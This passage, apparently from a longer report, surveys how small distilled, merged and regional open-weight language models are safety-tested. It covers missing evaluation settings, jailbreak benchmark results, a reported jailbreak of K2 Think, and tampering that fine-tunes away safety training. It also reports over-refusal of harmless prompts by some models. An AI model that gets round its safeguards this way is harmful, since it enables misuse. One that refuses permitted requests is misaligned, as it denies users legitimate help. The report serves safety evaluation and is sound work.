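Published benchmark scores are often impossible to check. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. At least one setting needed to repeat the test was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure.

The limit on output length was missing for 95.6%, and the temperature, which controls how randomly the software picks each token, was missing for 93.9%. Temperature can affect whether an R1 student refuses, because the refusal can depend on an opening sentence that the software picks partly at random. A short output limit can cut off a trace before the model answers, and a judge might then label the unfinished response harmless.

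For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only the developer or only outsiders reported results. In 181 cases, several organisations had reported the same measure for the same model, and in 94 of these their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold. Different settings may explain many of the gaps, but readers usually can't tell, because the settings are missing. For 180 pairs that both had tested, developers gave none of the basic settings, while outsiders gave 16.6% of them on average.

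Safety benchmarks were unusual in that developers were the only source for just 0.8% of results, compared with 15.1% for agent benchmarks. This is good for independence, but it also means that a model no outsider chooses to test may have no public safety score. Small distilled models are probably the most likely to lack one, since the collection leans towards the largest models.

### Two students made by individuals

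Hobbyists publish many distilled reasoning models, and some document their training carefully. Jackrong's *Qwen3.5-27B-GLM5.1-Distill-v1* describes a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on reasoning traces from the larger GLM-5.1. Most of the traces came from a collection that another user, Kassadin88, had published. Jackrong cleaned the collection and trained on a filtered part of it. A second, much smaller set came from Qwen3.5. Jackrong used LoRA, which takes less compute than full fine-tuning.

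The model card has sections on the training data, the training method and the reasoning style the student model should learn. Jackrong expects steadier multi-step reasoning and better instruction-following, but gives no scores for either.

Jackrong's model card mentions safety once, in a summary of another team's research on this kind of fine-tuning. Jackrong cites the research as support for the method and lists among its findings that "reasoning improves, while safety may degrade". The card contains no refusal rate, red-teaming or comparison with the original Qwen model, so readers can't tell from it whether the training made this model less safe. Its limitations section covers invented facts and unstable reasoning.

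Jackrong paid for the project personally, describes the model as a test version for learning and research, and warns that an individual lacks the resources of a large laboratory. These are good excuses, but testing the model on a few hundred harmful and harmless prompts would cost much less than training it did.

Jackrong's card also shows that a keyword match is weak evidence of disclosure. Applied mechanically, the keyword list that Chae and colleagues used would match the card in at least three categories. "Hallucinations" would count as a disclosure about false information, "transparently" as one about the supply chain, and "capability", which appears in a line about multilingual reasoning, as one about chemical, biological and nuclear dangers.

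A second student model, Gogeta70's *Qwen_3.6_27B_Opus*, is a 27B Qwen model fine-tuned on a public dataset of reasoning traces from Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. The dataset has 8,700 examples, according to its name. The model card is a few sentences long and doesn't mention safety. Gogeta70 writes that they ran no benchmarks, but that a "cursory test" suggested better output after much less reasoning. The admission that they ran no benchmarks is more useful to a cautious reader than a vague warning that the model may produce harmful content.

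The shorter reasoning should have a separate safety test. In models distilled from R1, the reasoning trace strongly affects whether the model refuses, so shortening it could make a model refuse more or less often.

These two models had only 44 and 30 downloads in a month. At that rate, neither would have passed the 100-download cut-off in the largest audit. Erfan and colleagues kept 3.3% of the 2.9 million public models they started from, so even their audit covers only a small, relatively popular share of published models.

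### Merged and compressed copies

Download counts for the original page also exclude downloads of copies that other people make. Gogeta70 supplies a ready-to-use 6-bit version and a 16-bit file that users can convert to other sizes. *Qwable-v2-GGUF*, from lordx64, offers compressed copies of a 35B Qwen student trained to imitate the reasoning style of Claude Opus 4.7. As with rico03's student, a safety test of one compressed file would not show whether the others are safe.

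Companies build on community students too. Kim, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Darwin Family*, describe how the Korean company VIDRAFT combined existing models without training them further. For its main model, Darwin-27B-Opus, one parent was Qwen3.5-27B and the other was a version of Qwen distilled from Claude Opus 4.6 traces. The basic formula for each block of parameters is

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + (1-r)\,\Delta_A + r\,\Delta_B$$

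Here θ_base is the value in the model that both parents came from, Δ_A and Δ_B are the changes each parent made to it, and r is the weight on the second parent. Suppose a parameter started at 0.50, and the parents changed it to 0.52 and 0.60. With r = 0.8, the merged value is 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.02 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.584. The full method also drops some changes at random.

This formula cannot predict whether the merged model will refuse a request that one parent refuses and the other complies with. VIDRAFT chose the weights with an automatic search that kept the candidates with the best reasoning scores, so a candidate would not have scored lower for losing its refusals.

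Kim and colleagues report scores on nine benchmarks for the resulting model, including 86.9% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. None of the nine measures refusals, and the closest to a safety test is TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

Darwin-35B-A3B-Opus, a member of the family, has a model by Jackrong as a parent, and the Hugging Face user bartowski has published compressed copies of it. Someone who runs one of those copies is using a Qwen model that three different parties have changed, so a safety result for the original Qwen would be poor evidence about the copy. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists distillation, merging and quantisation among the changes known to impair safety.

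### Small models from large developers

Large developers have far more resources for testing, but their documentation also has gaps. Casper and colleagues chose the most popular model or model family from each of the ten organisations with the most Hugging Face downloads among those that had released language models in 2025. They searched the technical reports and model cards for five kinds of safeguard that still matter once anyone can download and alter a model.

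| Model family | Safety filtering of training data | Tampering tests |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | A paragraph | A separate paper |
| Granite 3.3 (IBM) | A section | No mention |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft), Nemotron-Nano (NVIDIA) | A paragraph | No mention |
| Gemma 3 (Google), Qwen3 (Alibaba) | One to three sentences | No mention |
| DeepSeek-R1, EXAONE-Deep, GLM-4.5, Llada-8B | No mention | No mention |

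None of the ten mentioned the other three safeguards: tamper-resistant training, staged release, and methods for tracing where copies of a model go.

In a tampering test, the developer tries to undo the model's safety training, usually by fine-tuning it on harmful material, and measures what the altered model does. Tampering is a realistic threat for any downloaded model. Casper and colleagues report that when outsiders attack models trained to resist tampering, the best defences last for only a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. Apart from gpt-oss, they know of no leading open model whose developer reported a tampering test before release.

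When test results are listed under a family name, readers may not be able to tell which model the developer tested. Casper and colleagues gave a whole family a single entry when several sizes shared one report, as with Qwen3. gpt-oss comes in two sizes, of about 20 and 120 billion parameters, and only the smaller one fits on an ordinary gaming graphics card. A reader who wants to run that model would need to check which of the two OpenAI tampered with in its tests.

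A safety result for one model size may not hold for another. In tests by Agnihotri and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B fulfilled unsafe requests almost four times as often as Qwen3-4B. Users of the models distilled from R1 were in a worse position, because DeepSeek published safety results only for R1 itself.

For some small models, outside researchers have supplied the missing safety tests. Li and colleagues at Huawei, for example, tested gpt-oss-20B and Ministral-3-14B-Reasoning directly, rather than larger models from the same families. Results like these are more useful to someone choosing a model for a laptop than a long safety report about a larger related model.

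Casper and colleagues chose these models from download counts in October 2025, and some now have successors. VIDRAFT, for instance, has used Google's Gemma 4 in its merges. The table also leaves out safety work by Alibaba, IBM and NVIDIA, which have published separate models that screen requests and answers. Casper and colleagues excluded these because anyone can switch them off. A family or school wanting protection could still benefit from one if its hardware has room for a second model.

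### What silence proves

A missing report doesn't prove that a publisher skipped the test. Casper and colleagues make the same point about their own table, where gaps may mean that developers aren't using these safeguards, that they are using them without reporting it, or that effective methods don't exist yet.

DeepSeek published the results of its own safety and jailbreak tests of DeepSeek-R1, but the model's entry is blank because its documents mention none of the five safeguards in the audit. The audit didn't cover ordinary refusal tests or red-teaming, so a blank entry doesn't mean that the publisher reported no safety tests.

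How much silence proves depends on who is silent. Let p be the chance that a publisher of a certain kind tests its models, and q the chance that it reports a test it has run. If nobody reports tests that never happened, then

$$P(\text{tested} \mid \text{no report}) = \frac{p(1-q)}{p(1-q) + (1-p)}$$

A large company that reports no safety tests is probably more likely to have run one than a hobbyist who reports none. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 90% of large companies test and 60% of those report it. A company that reports nothing then has a 78% chance of having tested (0.36 ÷ 0.46). If only 10% of hobbyists test, but 80% of those report it because they have little reason to keep it quiet, the chance for a hobbyist who reports nothing is about 2% (0.02 ÷ 0.92). Gogeta70 confirmed that there were no benchmarks to report.

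The formula also depends on the assumption that publishers are equally likely to report good and bad results. But a company that found its small model answering dangerous questions would have a reason to omit the result, so a company that reports nothing may have run a test and got a bad result.

The user can't rely on an unpublished test in any of these cases, but the remedies differ. A large company that has already tested its small model can publish the results and settings with almost no extra work. For hobbyists' models, somebody has to run the tests first, and Casper and colleagues list the evaluation of thousands of models as an unsolved technical problem. Erfan and colleagues count about 1.1 million public models added to Hugging Face in 2025, or roughly 3,100 a day. No red team could test that many, so for most of these models the only test anyone is likely to run is a short automatic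 one.

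## How often regional releases are tested, and what tests find

Nobody seems to have counted how many regional releases are safety-tested before publication. A regional release is a model built or adapted for one country, region or language group, often with public money. Audits of model cards don't separate these models from the rest. Outside researchers have tested several, but nearly all were ordinary chat models rather than reasoning models.

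Most safety research focuses on English. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of nearly 300 safety publications in which over 90% ignored other languages. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 papers, selected from about 1,500 on languages with little digital text. The review covers training methods, attacks and benchmarks, so it would not include a government-backed model that nobody had written a paper about. It also reports that many of these languages, especially African ones, have fewer safety benchmarks than languages in other regions. A developer in Nigeria or Ethiopia may therefore have few ready-made tests to run.

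Chae, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs*, examined models that six companies or institutes had developed as national alternatives to the dominant American ones. Four of the developers (Mistral, Alibaba, Naver and LG) had published technical reports that addressed safety. The documents for Thailand's Typhoon and AI Sweden's Nordic model described no safety measures. The sample was small and hand-picked, so it can't give a rate for the whole field. Chae and colleagues also couldn't tell whether the four developers that addressed safety had kept up the work in later versions.

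### K2 Think and its second version

K2 Think is a regional reasoning model from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi, which published the model's training recipe and safety results. Compressed to 4 bits, the model fits on a single 24 GB graphics card. The second version is too big for that card, but it shows how MBZUAI's testing changed. The table covers only this one well-documented family, so it doesn't show how other regional developers behave.

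| | K2 Think | K2 Think V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Released | September 2025 | January 2026 |
| Parameters | 32 billion | 70 billion |
| Starting model | Qwen2.5-32B (base) | MBZUAI's own K2 V2 Instruct |
| Trained on distilled traces | Yes | Not stated |
| Safety tests | 23 public benchmarks, 100 cases each | Public benchmarks, plus tests specific to the region and its culture |
| Who ran the safety tests | The developer | The developer |
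| Main result | 75% overall | 83% to 98%, depending on the area |

The first version is similar to R1's 32B student and started from the same base model. In *K2-Think*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned that base model on AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled, an existing collection of reasoning traces and answers, then used reinforcement learning on nearly 92,000 problems with checkable answers in fields such as mathematics, code and logic. They list no safety category for either stage, so any refusals the model learned probably came from the collection's general chat examples.

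The K2 Think team tested the small model itself, unlike DeepSeek, which did not test its distilled models. The scores below are shares of safe behaviour, so higher is better.

| Area | Benchmarks | Average | Best result | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 7 | 83% | 99% (HarmfulQ) | 49% (PhysicalSafety) |
| Longer conversations | 3 | 89% | 99% (DialogueSafety) | 73% (DICES350) |
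| Cybersecurity and data protection | 3 | 56% | 86% (personal data) | 35% (keeping the system prompt secret) |
| Jailbreaks | 10 | 72% | 96% (Few-Shot Attack) | 37% (LatentJailbreak) |

The overall score of 75% is the average of the four areas, and some individual results were much worse. The model behaved safely on only 47% of requests for help with cyberattacks and 56% of HarmBench's harmful requests. With 100 cases per benchmark, a score near 50% could be off by about 10 points either way, but these results would be poor even at the top of that range.

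Cheng and colleagues call this work red-teaming, but they describe a set of fixed public benchmarks. They compare K2 Think with 11 other models on reasoning but not on safety, so readers can't tell whether it is safer than, for example, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They don't name the judge used in the safety tests. They also don't say whether they tested the downloadable model alone or the full service, in which a second model writes a plan and a judge picks the best of three answers. Someone who downloads only the parameters gets neither of these steps. The only multilingual result is a score of 83% on a jailbreak test, with no separate figure for Arabic.

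SecurityWeek's *UAE's K2 Think AI Jailbroken Through Its Own Transparency Features* reports that researchers at the security firm Adversa AI got past the safeguards of the recently launched K2 Think model. A single jailbreak shows that a determined outsider can succeed, but it doesn't provide a success rate to compare with the benchmark scores.

MBZUAI's *K2 Think V2* (2026), the announcement of the second version, reports much better results. The model behaved safely in about 98% of tests on violence, hate, crime and medical content, and in 97% on discrimination and toxicity. It did worst on privacy and physical safety, at 83%, which the developer labelled a critical risk. It also refused 89.5% of requests to write software exploits, which MBZUAI describes as an improvement of over 66% on earlier releases. Whether the 66% means percentage points or a relative gain, it doesn't match the first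 version's 47% on cyberattack requests, so the two versions' figures probably come from different tests.

It is hard to tell what made the second version safer. It is more than twice the size of the first, and it started from an instruction-tuned model, which MBZUAI credits for its strong baseline. MBZUAI also wrote that the update fixed an over-refusal problem in the previous model. Cheng and colleagues had mentioned a need for better "refusal calibration" in 2025 but had given no over-refusal score, so early users could not know how large the problem was.

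An outside firm, Artificial Analysis, also evaluated the second version. It measured reasoning, handling of long documents and how often the model made things up. That rate fell from 89% for the starting model to 52% for the second version. The developer ran the tests of harmful requests.

### Regional models and the models they came from

Many regional developers take an existing open model and train it further on local text. Outside tests have found that this training sometimes weakens refusals, as fine-tuning on harmless data often does, and sometimes adds local safety examples that the original lacked.

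Chae and colleagues found large losses in safety. They put ten harmful questions, two on each of five topics, into each of 75 jailbreak templates, which gave 750 responses per model. Attacks succeeded 15.6% of the time against Meta's Llama 3 8B. Typhoon and the Nordic model, both built on Llama 3 8B, had rates roughly two to three times as high. Models from companies with mainly domestic reach had rates from 32.2% to 73.6%.

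The 750 responses come from only ten questions and one method of attack, so they are weaker evidence than they seem. Chae and colleagues describe all the models they tested as instruction-tuned, but if the Thai and Swedish developers started from the base version of Llama 3, their models never had Meta's safety training to lose. Most of the models distilled from R1 similarly never had Alibaba's safety training.

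Typhoon's weaker safety did not come with better local knowledge in this study. It answered 45.8% of the Thai exam questions correctly, compared with 47.1% for Llama 3 8B and 72.7% for GPT-4o. Naver's HyperCLOVA X answered 71.7% of the Korean questions correctly, compared with 37.9% for Llama 3 8B, though it is also a larger model.

*IndoSafety* (Azmi, Al Kautsar and colleagues, 2025) found another large gap when it tested ten models on about 2,000 harmful prompts in formal Indonesian. Some prompts were translated and localised from English, and others were written about Indonesian religion, history and customs. SahabatAI, an Indonesian model based on Google's Gemma 2 9B, gave unsafe answers to 19.3% of them, while Google's own chat version of Gemma 2 9B did so for 5.2%, the lowest rate in the study. Sailor2, a Southeast Asian model, had the highest rate at 36.7%.

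Results are more encouraging for the SEA-LION models, which the national programme AI Singapore develops for Southeast Asia. Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) compared them with the models they were built on in an appendix to *SEA-SafeguardBench*. The table shows the share of unsafe responses to native speakers' prompts about local culture.

| Model | Prompts in English | Prompts in Southeast Asian languages |
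|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 14.4% | 27.9% |
| SEA-LION v3 9B | 11.3% | 18.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.8% | 29.1% |
| SEA-LION v3 70B | 8.7% | 19.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11.1% | 15.3% |
| SEA-LION v4 27B | 11.9% | 16.2% |

Both version 3 models were clearly safer than their starting models. The version 4 model was slightly less safe than Gemma 3, though the difference of under one point could easily be chance. Gemma 3 was already much better in these languages than Gemma 2, so regional training had less to improve.

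Tasawong and colleagues also concluded that the SEA-LION models refused less often than their starting models, but the published response rates can't support that. SEA-LION v3 9B, Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B have identical rates on all six measures, to the first decimal place, and so do the other two SEA-LION models. Three different models are very unlikely to match that closely, so someone probably copied the numbers by mistake. Without the correct numbers, we can't rule out that SEA-LION became safer partly by refusing more often.

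The choice of judge is another problem. Gemma 3 27B judged the cultural responses in Southeast Asian languages, including its own and those of the SEA-LION model built on it. A different model judged the English responses. The comparison between the version 3 models and their starting models is the most reliable, because the same judge assessed both models in each pair and neither was built on Gemma 3.

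*IndoSafety* also tested a SEA-LION model, but a labelling error makes it unclear which version. The results list SEA-LION v3 9B, which is built on Gemma 2, with 13.3% unsafe answers, while the description of the models names the 8B version, which is built on Llama 3.1. The model did worse than Google's Gemma 2 (5.2%) if it was the 9B version, but better than Meta's Llama 3.1 8B (24.4%) if it was the 8B version.

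Ukarapol, Chukamphaeng and colleagues (2026), in *ThaiSafetyBench*, tested 24 models on 1,954 harmful Thai prompts and compared several regional models with the multilingual models they were built from. Some regional models were safer than their originals and others were less safe. Ukarapol and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from how carefully each developer chose its training data. Larger models were consistently safer than smaller ones from the same family, which is a disadvantage for laptop users because laptops can often run only the smaller models.

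SeaLLMs-v3-7B stood out among the regional models. It was about as safe in Thai as the closed commercial models, and in *IndoSafety* it gave unsafe answers to 8.5% of prompts, compared with 11.6% for GPT-4o. These similar results came from separate groups testing in different languages. A model that fits on an ordinary gaming graphics card can therefore be fairly safe in a regional language, at least against direct requests.

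### The language of the request

Regional models are often least safe in the smaller languages of their own region. SahabatAI gave unsafe answers to 13.6% of Azmi and colleagues' prompts in formal Indonesian, 19.8% in colloquial Indonesian, 26.6% in Javanese and 34.8% in Sundanese. These were translations of the same 500 prompts, so the subject matter doesn't explain the difference. Testing only in formal Indonesian would have missed the higher rates of unsafe answers in the other three.

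Tasawong and colleagues found a similar but smaller drop. On general safety prompts, Llama 3.1 70B's safe responses fell from 90.9% in English to 83.6% in Southeast Asian languages. Most of the other models also gave fewer safe responses in those languages, although Gemma 3 27B didn't. SEA-LION v3 70B fell only from 96.3% to 94.2%, so regional training may narrow the safety gap between languages.

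In *IndicSafe*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) gave ten models 500 prompts, each translated into 12 languages, including Hindi, Tamil, Odia and Urdu. GPT-4o labelled each response as safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous. All 12 versions of a prompt got the same label only 12.8% of the time.

That figure makes the problem look worse than it is. Agreement across 12 languages is a very strict standard. If each language independently had an 85% chance of getting a prompt's usual label, all 12 would get it only

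0.85¹² ≈ 14%

of the time. The labels also treat a refusal as different from a safe answer. A model that politely explains the facts in Hindi and declines in Odia counts as inconsistent, even though neither response does any harm.

The differences between models are more informative. Grok-3 gave unsafe responses 1% of the time, while the two smallest models, Mistral-7B and Qwen1.5-7B, did so 45.5% and 49.5% of the time. Both are old, so newer models of that size may do better. Mistral-7B also refused 61.6% of the harmless prompts in Punjabi.

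None of the ten models tested in *IndicSafe* was built in India, so the study provides little evidence about Indian releases such as those from Sarvam. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri also cut off every response after 200 tokens. Anyone testing a reasoning model would need to raise that limit, because many reasoning traces would otherwise end before the answer.

### Models that look safe because they don't understand

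A low attack success rate can mean that a model refused, or that it did not understand the question. Choi and colleagues counted irrelevant or incoherent replies separately from refusals that recognised the harmful intent. They wrote 450 attack prompts for each of ten countries, based on local scams, laws and disputes, such as fraud involving the large deposits that Korean tenants pay.

If A is the percentage of attacks that succeed and N the percentage that draw an irrelevant or incoherent reply, the percentage that the model properly refuses is

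$$R = 100 - A - N$$

A model's attack success rate can be low partly because it often replies with nonsense. Suppose attacks on one model succeed 25% of the time, produce nonsense 60% of the time, and are refused 15% of the time. For a second model, the figures are 50%, 10%, and 40%. The first model could become more dangerous as soon as its developer improves its ability in the language being tested.

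This seems to happen with real regional models. Among the 27 local models that Choi and colleagues tested, those with lower attack success rates tended to give more irrelevant or incoherent replies, with a correlation of −0.81. Some negative correlation is unavoidable because both figures are shares of the same total, so a larger share for one leaves less room for the other. But the correlation is still strong enough to make attack success alone a poor basis for ranking local models.

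Averaged over the ten countries, these prompts also succeeded 47.1% of the time against GPT-5.4 and 43.4% against Gemini 3.1 Pro, both leading models. GPT-5.4's rate ranged from 33.8% for Türkiye to 63.8% for the United Arab Emirates. The rates are high partly because Choi and colleagues kept only prompts that had already worked against at least one of three other models.

Safety in Arabic looks weak in other tests as well. *Redteaming Leading Arabic LLMs with ASAS* (2026) introduced 801 human-written Arabic prompts covering eight kinds of harm and eight attack strategies. The best of seven leading models scored 68% for safety. K2 Think's developer would learn more from a test like this than from another English benchmark.

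### Disagreement about what counts as safe

Some regional tests cover both harms that nearly everyone recognises and violations of local political or legal rules. *IndoSafety* counts an answer as harmful if it supports a region's separation from Indonesia. *ThaiSafetyBench* has a category for content that might offend or undermine reverence for the monarchy. Ukarapol and colleagues left that category's 65 prompts out of the public release to comply with Thai regulations, so outsiders can't repeat the full test.

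Local people don't always agree on these subjects either. Tasawong and colleagues found that their annotators disagreed about whether criticism of the Thai royal family was safe. They labeled cases without a clear majority "sensitive", which is more honest than forcing a verdict. But most safety filters can only classify content as safe or harmful, so the researchers still had to count the sensitive cases as one or the other when they scored the filters.

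A developer could raise a model's total score by making it refuse political questions, even if it still helps with fraud, so someone choosing a model needs the results for each category. In *IndoSafety*, for example, misinformation was one of the worst areas for every kind of model. More than half of Sailor2's responses in that category were unsafe, compared with 20% to 40% for the other models.

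Prompts tied to local culture seem to expose weaknesses. In *ThaiSafetyBench*, attacks grounded in Thai life consistently succeeded more often than general attacks in Thai. A translated English benchmark would have missed that difference, though it would still be an easy place to start.

### A repair that carried over to other languages

Azmi and colleagues also showed that a regional developer can fix much of the problem with a small fine-tuning dataset. They fine-tuned Sailor2, the least safe model in their study, on 2,014 harmful prompts in formal Indonesian, paired with safe responses from GPT-4o. The table shows Sailor2's unsafe responses to 500 test prompts in each language variety.

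| Language variety | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Formal Indonesian | 40.2% | 7.0% |
| Colloquial Indonesian | 32.8% | 5.8% |
| Javanese | 39.2% | 9.0% |
| Sundanese | 35.6% | 9.0% |

The improvement carried over to Javanese and Sundanese, even though the safety examples included neither. Scores on six Indonesian knowledge and reasoning benchmarks fell by less than one point at worst. These results are more encouraging than those of the English-language repair studies, which mostly didn't test other languages.

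The true gain is probably smaller than the one in the table. The test and training prompts came from the same pool, and GPT-4o wrote the training responses and also judged the results, so it may have favoured answers similar to its own. The experiment also didn't measure over-refusal, so Sailor2 may now decline harmless questions about religion or history. Sailor2 is a chat model. Distilled reasoning models often need safety examples that include a reasoning trace, so repeating the experiment on a regional reasoning model would require new responses, though the Indonesian prompts already exist.

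### Who runs the regional tests

Several of the groups that test regional models also make them.

| Test | Who ran it | Regional models tested |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereign-model study | Seoul National University | Chat models from France, China, South Korea, Thailand and Sweden |
| *ThaiSafetyBench* | Mostly staff of the Thai group SCBX | 12 Thai and Southeast Asian models |
| *IndoSafety* | Universitas Indonesia and MBZUAI | Sailor2, SeaLLMs, SEA-LION and SahabatAI |
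| *SEA-SafeguardBench* | AI Singapore, Google and the Thai institute VISTEC | Three SEA-LION models |
| *IndicSafe* | Oracle | None |
| *XL-SafetyBench* | AIM Intelligence, Microsoft, Korea's AI safety institute and others | 27 local models |

SCBX makes Typhoon and AI Singapore makes SEA-LION, so neither test is a fully independent check on those models. About 19% of the Thai test's prompts come from a dataset that Typhoon 2's developers had already used for safety training, which should give Typhoon 2 an advantage. But Sailor2 came last in *IndoSafety*, even though Fajri Koto helped write both that paper and the one that introduced Sailor2.

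Hardly any of this testing has covered small regional reasoning models. The regional models in the sovereign-model study, *IndoSafety* and the SEA-LION comparison were all chat models, and Ukarapol and colleagues don't identify any of their regional models as reasoning models. Some tests did include leading commercial reasoning models, such as GPT-5 in *ThaiSafetyBench*. For a distilled regional model like the first K2 Think, the main published evidence is still the developer's own.

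Governments have begun to take part in testing. In late 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority ran a red-teaming challenge in which people from nine Asian countries looked for cultural bias in four models, including SEA-LION. Human testers can notice an insult or a stereotype that an automatic judge would miss. But the challenge took place before DeepSeek released R1, so it couldn't have covered models distilled from R1, and it looked for only one of the faults a distilled model might have.

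Japan, South Korea and Singapore also have public AI safety institutes. Two staff members at the Korean institute co-wrote *XL-SafetyBench*, which is the clearest link between such an institute and tests of local models. It is unclear whether any of the three institutes counted small distilled models as part of its work in 2026. An institute with limited staff has good reason to test the most capable systems before a 7B model that someone adapted at home.

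Automatic judges could extend testing to more models, but the cheap ones are not yet accurate enough to use without human review. Ukarapol and colleagues released a small classifier that labels Thai responses as safe or harmful, so that developers don't have to pay for a commercial judge. It labeled 84.4% of held-out examples correctly, but 79.5% of the full dataset was safe, so labeling every response safe would have been almost as accurate. A small developer could use the classifier to choose which responses to review, but would still need a Thai speaker to review them.

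## Does small size justify less testing?

The case for testing small models less than large ones rests on four premises:

1. Small models are less capable than large ones.
2. Less capable models can do less harm.
3. People who want harmful help can get it elsewhere.
4. Testers are scarce, so they should spend their time on stronger models.

The argument that small models need less testing works fairly well for cyberattacks and weapons, but much less well for bad advice and careless agents, because a model doesn't need much skill to cause harm in those ways.

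### How far small models trail the leaders

A small model is weaker than the best model available when it is released, but it may match the best model from a year earlier. In August 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared leading models with models that fit on one top gaming graphics card, such as NVIDIA's RTX 5090. The single-card models matched the best performance from 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch AI warned that the real lag may be somewhat longer, because small open models are more likely to be optimised for particular benchmarks.

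The comparison included distilled models. DeepSeek's later 8B distilled model, from May 2025, scored 61% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 60% seven months earlier. But Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached 84% by May 2025, so the distilled model was more than 20 points behind the best model at the time.

Epoch AI doesn't seem to have updated that estimate, but scores from 2026 suggest a lag of about five months on one common measure. In August, the investor Tunguz reported that Qwen3.8-27B scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. That was one point more than GLM-5.2, a model 28 times its size. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated in June that GLM-5.2 had matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months. Another two months passed before Qwen3.8-27B's score appeared. The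 best closed model, Claude Fable 5, had already scored 60 in June.

These scores somewhat overstate what people get on a laptop. Artificial Analysis tests full-precision copies on servers, and *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) estimates that a 4-bit copy typically scores 1 to 3 points lower.

A small gap on a benchmark can also hide a large practical difference. Ellis, in *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool*, compares results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. Qwen3.6-27B solved 77.2% and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 88.6%. Ellis warns against concluding that local models are only 12% behind. The local model failed twice as often, and the difference grows when a job has many steps. If a job needed ten such fixes in a row, with independent chances and no second attempts, the two models would finish it

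$$0.772^{10} \approx 7.5\% \quad\text{and}\quad 0.886^{10} \approx 30\%$$

of the time.

Most other published estimates of the gap cover open models of any size, so they mainly describe models that need a server. Epoch AI put the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its own capability index. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gives an October estimate of 6 to 7 months for cybersecurity, based on GLM-5.3.

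| Estimate | Models covered | Ability measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, August 2025 | Fit on one gaming card | General | 6 to 12 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open models of any size | General | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Open models of any size | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open models of any size | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

None of these estimates gives the cybersecurity lag for a model that fits on one card, which is the figure the argument most needs.

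Any exemption based on size would also go out of date quickly. According to *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop*, the best model that a 128 GB laptop could run in May 2024 had 70 billion parameters and scored 10 on the Artificial Analysis index. Two years later, a model with 27 billion parameters scored 46. A 2024 rule exempting models under 30 billion parameters would have exempted this one, though it was far stronger than anything a laptop could run when the rule was written.

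### Same size, different skill

Training data can make two models of the same size differ considerably in skill. OpenAI's comparison of full reasoning traces with summaries is an example, since both student models started as copies of one model. 日本時事新聞 also gives the scores before reinforcement learning, which help separate the effect of the traces from the effect of later training. All figures are for the largest reasoning allowance.

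| Test | Stage | Summaries | Full traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench | After | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before reinforcement learning | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | After | 30.6% | 38.4% |

The copy trained on full traces scored higher than the copy trained on summaries both before and after reinforcement learning, but reinforcement learning raised scores more than the choice of training text did. On SEC-bench Pro, it raised the summary-trained copy from almost zero to 30.6% and narrowed the gap between the two copies from 11.8 points to 7.8. On ExploitBench, the gap widened from 6.4 points to 9.8. These gaps may not hold on home hardware, where the reasoning allowance is smaller.

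OpenAI concluded that large quantities of full traces can teach skills beyond the original work, even if that work was permitted. It plans to repeat the experiment with other students and training methods. The news report doesn't give the student's size, so it's unclear from this result how much a 4B model would gain.

The experiment does give publishers a reason not to judge a student model by its parameter count or by how harmless its training data looks. The traces recorded defensive work, but ExploitBench measures the ability to exploit flaws. Anyone who fine-tunes a small model on security traces should therefore test its offensive skills as well as its refusals.

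### Severe misuse depends on skill

The second premise is strongest for severe misuse, such as attacks on computer networks or the development of biological weapons. These tasks usually have many steps, and failing at one can stop the whole attempt. A model that often fails partway is therefore much less useful to an attacker, even if it never refuses. Zhou and colleagues' comparison of unsafe answers supports this, since the stronger reasoner's answers were more useful.

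Retries weaken this protection, because someone running a model at home can repeat an attempt for the price of electricity. If a ten-step job succeeds 7.5% of the time, 30 independent attempts give about a 90% chance of at least one success. In practice, attempts often fail for the same reason, so the true chance would probably be lower. Retries help most when a program can check the result, which is often possible in hacking, whereas checking in biology may require weeks of laboratory work.

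The most worrying recent results come from large models. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes tests by the non-profit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 refused no tasks in offensive hacking or in biology with possible military uses. An institute with the budget for only one thorough test of severe misuse should run it on a large model like these.

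### Everyday harm depends more on users and supervision

Bad medical advice can hurt someone even if the model that gave it could never help build a weapon. A rough estimate of such harm is

$$\text{cases per year} = U \times q \times e \times a$$

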